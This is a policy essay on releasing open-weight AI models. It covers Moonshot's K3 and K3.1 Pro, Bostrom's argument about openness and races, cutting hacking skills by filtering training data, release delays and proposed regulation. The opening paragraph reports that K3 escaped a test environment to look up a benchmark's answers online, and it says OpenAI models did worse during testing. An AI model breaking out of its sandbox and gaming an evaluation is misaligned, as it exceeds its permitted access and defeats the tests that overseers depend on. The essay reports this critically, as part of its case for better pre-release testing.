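Outsiders can get very little time to test a model before its weights are public, as happened with Moonshot's K3. Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes published their results on 23 July and called them preliminary. They had run only selected tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and their overall rating of K3's hacking ability came from a single benchmark. Moonshot then released the weights, as The Decoder reports. In August, when anybody could already have had a copy, K3 escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online,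 according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

None of this shows that Moonshot cut its testing short to hurt a rival. Its shortage of computers is a better explanation for its releases. OpenAI's models also did something worse than K3's escape during testing, though OpenAI could still change or withdraw them afterwards.

### Bostrom's argument about races

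The best-known analysis of openness and competition predates these models. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017), a philosopher then at Oxford, asked what would happen if AI developers published their code, algorithms and scientific ideas as they worked. He assessed how this would affect two problems. The control problem is how to build very advanced AI that does what its designers intend. The political problem is how to ensure that whoever controls such AI uses it for the common good.

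He argues that if everyone has the same algorithms, developers will differ only in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front.

A leader with close competitors cannot easily pause. Suppose making an AI system safe takes six months of work that can't begin until the system is otherwise finished. A developer with a one-year lead can do this work and stay ahead, but one with a two-month lead has to skip it or fall behind a competitor who may be less careful. More competitors make this worse. If each independently has a 5% chance of being willing to go ahead without safeguards, the chance that at least one will is 14% with three competitors and 64% with twenty.

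The same pressure applies to safety measures that make a system worse. If the safe version of a model runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one, a leader can use it without falling behind only while nobody else has anything comparable.

Bostrom's conclusions about how openness affects who controls advanced AI are more mixed. Close competition makes it harder for one company to keep the benefits of advanced AI to itself, which was one of Elon Musk's stated reasons for founding OpenAI. If computing power then decides who leads, influence will tend to follow existing wealth and government power. But if computing power is plentiful and only one idea is missing, publication could help a small group find it and take control.

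He also worried about a world with many independent powers, because some future technology may be easy to attack with and very hard to defend against. The more groups have it, the more likely one of them is to use it. He doubted that many competing AI systems would keep each other in check, because developers who share code may build systems with the same flaws.

Bostrom also saw advantages in openness. Outside researchers may be less prone to wishful thinking about a system's safety than the people building it, and they may care more about safety than about performance. He thought developers should share safety techniques freely and favoured openness about their goals. He expected openness to have good effects in the near term, but he was concerned about the last stage before very advanced AI. He suggested that a project might publish early and close later, though he recognised that a promise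 to share means little if the developer can withdraw it.

Safety researchers disagreed about this even then. In *Clopen AI*, a response to an early version of the debate, Krakovna (2016) wrote that many were justifiably afraid of a few people creating a generally capable AI and choosing its values.

### How the argument has fared

OpenAI and Meta both opened early and closed later. As Bostrom expected, their earlier openness gave outsiders no claim on later models.

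Competition among the leading AI developers is close, but published weights are probably not the main reason. The best open models trail the closed ones by several months, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are often closer than that to each other. If one of them paused for six months, another closed developer would overtake it first. Open developers would matter most if the leading closed companies agreed to slow down together. That pause could last only about as long as their joint lead over DeepSeek and Moonshot, unless those two joined it.

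Published weights also differ from the openness that Bostrom had in mind. He was writing about methods, which help a competitor build the next system, and weights reveal few methods. The papers that some developers publish with their weights come closer to what he meant.

Leading developers have also shown some restraint despite the competition, limiting their strongest hacking models to a few hundred organisations even though this costs them sales. The limits kept the strongest tools from most attackers for a time, since K3 was well behind the restricted models. ORF Middle East argues that the restrictions moved the frontier elsewhere without reducing attacks, since Chinese companies now lead in open models, and this is partly true.

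Bostrom's worry about shared flaws looks more serious now than in 2017. By September 2025, most new adaptations posted on Hugging Face were based on Chinese models, and a flaw in a popular model could pass to thousands of others adapted from it.

His critics have a good case on concentrated power. The American export controls of June 2026 showed that one government can cut foreign customers off from the best closed models, and the industry letter warns that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Already holding a model's weights protects people against both risks, but it doesn't give them a say in what the next model is like, which was the power Krakovna described.

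### Removing dangerous training material

A developer can try to publish a model that never learned a dangerous skill. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company had noticed the model's ability to break into software improving with more training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the ability to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the later stage of training, when the model practises and is rewarded for success. It removed both and kept ordinary programming tasks.

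Moonshot then tested versions trained with and without this material. For each task, the model received a program's source code and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw in software such as the Linux kernel, and had three tries to gain full control of the program.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained on the security material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
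| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

Removing the material doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% of tasks to 19%, but the released model still succeeds about four times out of five. The rest of the new training had improved the model so much that the removal cancelled only about a sixth of its gain over K3. These figures come from Moonshot's own test, which seems to be easier than the government test, since K3 achieved full control in none of 41 tasks on the latter.

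Anybody who has the weights can also get round the filter by training the model further on the missing material, though this takes data, skill and computers. It would be easier to download DeepSeek's model, which scored higher on the same test. Moonshot's restraint does little to reduce misuse unless its competitors show restraint too. Bostrom makes a similar point about safety measures that make a product worse.

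Moonshot justified the release by saying that K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, and that it did not want open weights to push the frontier of hacking ability forward. It also argued that open models help people check old code that nobody else reviews. But this standard loosens as closed models improve. If they become twice as good at hacking, it allows an open model to become almost twice as good too. A fixed limit would stop a release once a model could do a certain amount of damage, regardless of what closed models could do.

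Moonshot may also have had political reasons for its caution. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) links the decision to growing fears of AI-powered hacking, and Constantin notes that the White House had accused the company in July of using banned chips. Even so, few developers have published a comparison like this one, and regulators could ask others to do the same.

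### Testing and waiting

Tests before release protect the public only if a bad result can stop the release. They should also measure what the model can do once users have removed its safeguards, as UK AISI / CAISI did for the American closed models. Even a careful test is likely to find less than attackers eventually will. AISI thinks its methods slightly underestimated open models because it did not try to get the best possible performance from them. Two of the groups CrowdStrike studied had built sophisticated software to guide their models through attacks, and such tools keep improving after the weights are released.

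A developer could also adapt the SNP Consortium's three-month delay by selling access to a new model first and publishing the weights after a fixed period. Defenders could use the model to find and repair flaws before the weights were released. AISI already describes the gap between closed and open models as a window for such repairs.

The benefit of delaying a release depends on how fast defenders repair flaws. Suppose a new model could find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software. If defenders repair half of the remaining flaws each month, 125 are left after three months and about 16 after six. If they repair a tenth each month, 729 are left after three months and 531 after six, so a six-month wait achieves much less at the slower rate.

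The consortium's legal filings protected its markers while it waited. A company trying to undercut a rival has no such protection, and every month it waits reduces the effect on the rival. Waiting suits a company that sells access to its models, as Meta did while it held back Muse Spark's weights. The companies that most need to wait are therefore the least likely to, unless a rule requires it or someone pays them.

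### Safe harbours, exemptions and bills

Leading American laboratories want an exemption from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes granting it to companies that promise to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation.

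A fixed schedule would remove the temptation to time a release against a competitor, and the model would be evaluated before its weights became public. But if a company loses its exemption when its model fails, both the company and the evaluator will be under pressure to see the model pass. The exemption would also give no incentive to a lagging company that does not want it.

Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, proposes that the American government promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety, and pay only on delivery. Developers would then have a financial reason to do testing that slows them down. Good models of this kind could win over businesses that now use less secure ones, but they would do little to stop attackers, who could still choose whichever model has the fewest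 limits.

The European Union's AI Act exempts open-source developers from some disclosure and documentation duties unless they make money from the model, according to Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*. A company could therefore keep the exemption if it gives its model away purely to lower a rival's prices, but lose it if it charges large hosts for using the model.

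The Act limits the damage by excluding from the exemption any model it classes as posing a systemic risk. It presumes such a risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must test them and reduce serious risks whether or not they publish the weights, so the exemption matters mainly for smaller models.

Qiu and colleagues modelled how exemptions of this kind affect a developer's choice and found that the effect depends on how good its model is to begin with. In an invented example, the rules cost a closed developer 30. A company with a strong model earns 100 before that cost if it keeps the model closed and 20 if it opens it, so it stays closed. A company with a weak model earns 40 closed and 20 open, so it opens the model to avoid the cost. The exemption thus encourages releases mostly from companies that are behind. The analysis covers developers'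 profits but not harm to other people, so it doesn't show whether the extra releases are worthwhile.

Most rules for AI assume that someone stays in control of the system. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) examines why the usual safeguards so often fail once the weights are public, and the frontier AI bills before the US Congress in late 2026 have the same problem. An order to withdraw a dangerous model would work against a closed developer but do almost nothing about published weights, so regulators would have to act before an open model is released.

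An American law would also do little about models that Chinese companies publish in China. If it only delayed American releases, attackers and the businesses that American developers hoped to win as customers could use Chinese models in the meantime. Hedlin argues that the two governments could more easily agree on common standards if both countries had leading open models, because each would then be giving up something similar. China could enforce such an agreement at home through its draft export controls, which would require a licence to publish the weights of its most capable models.
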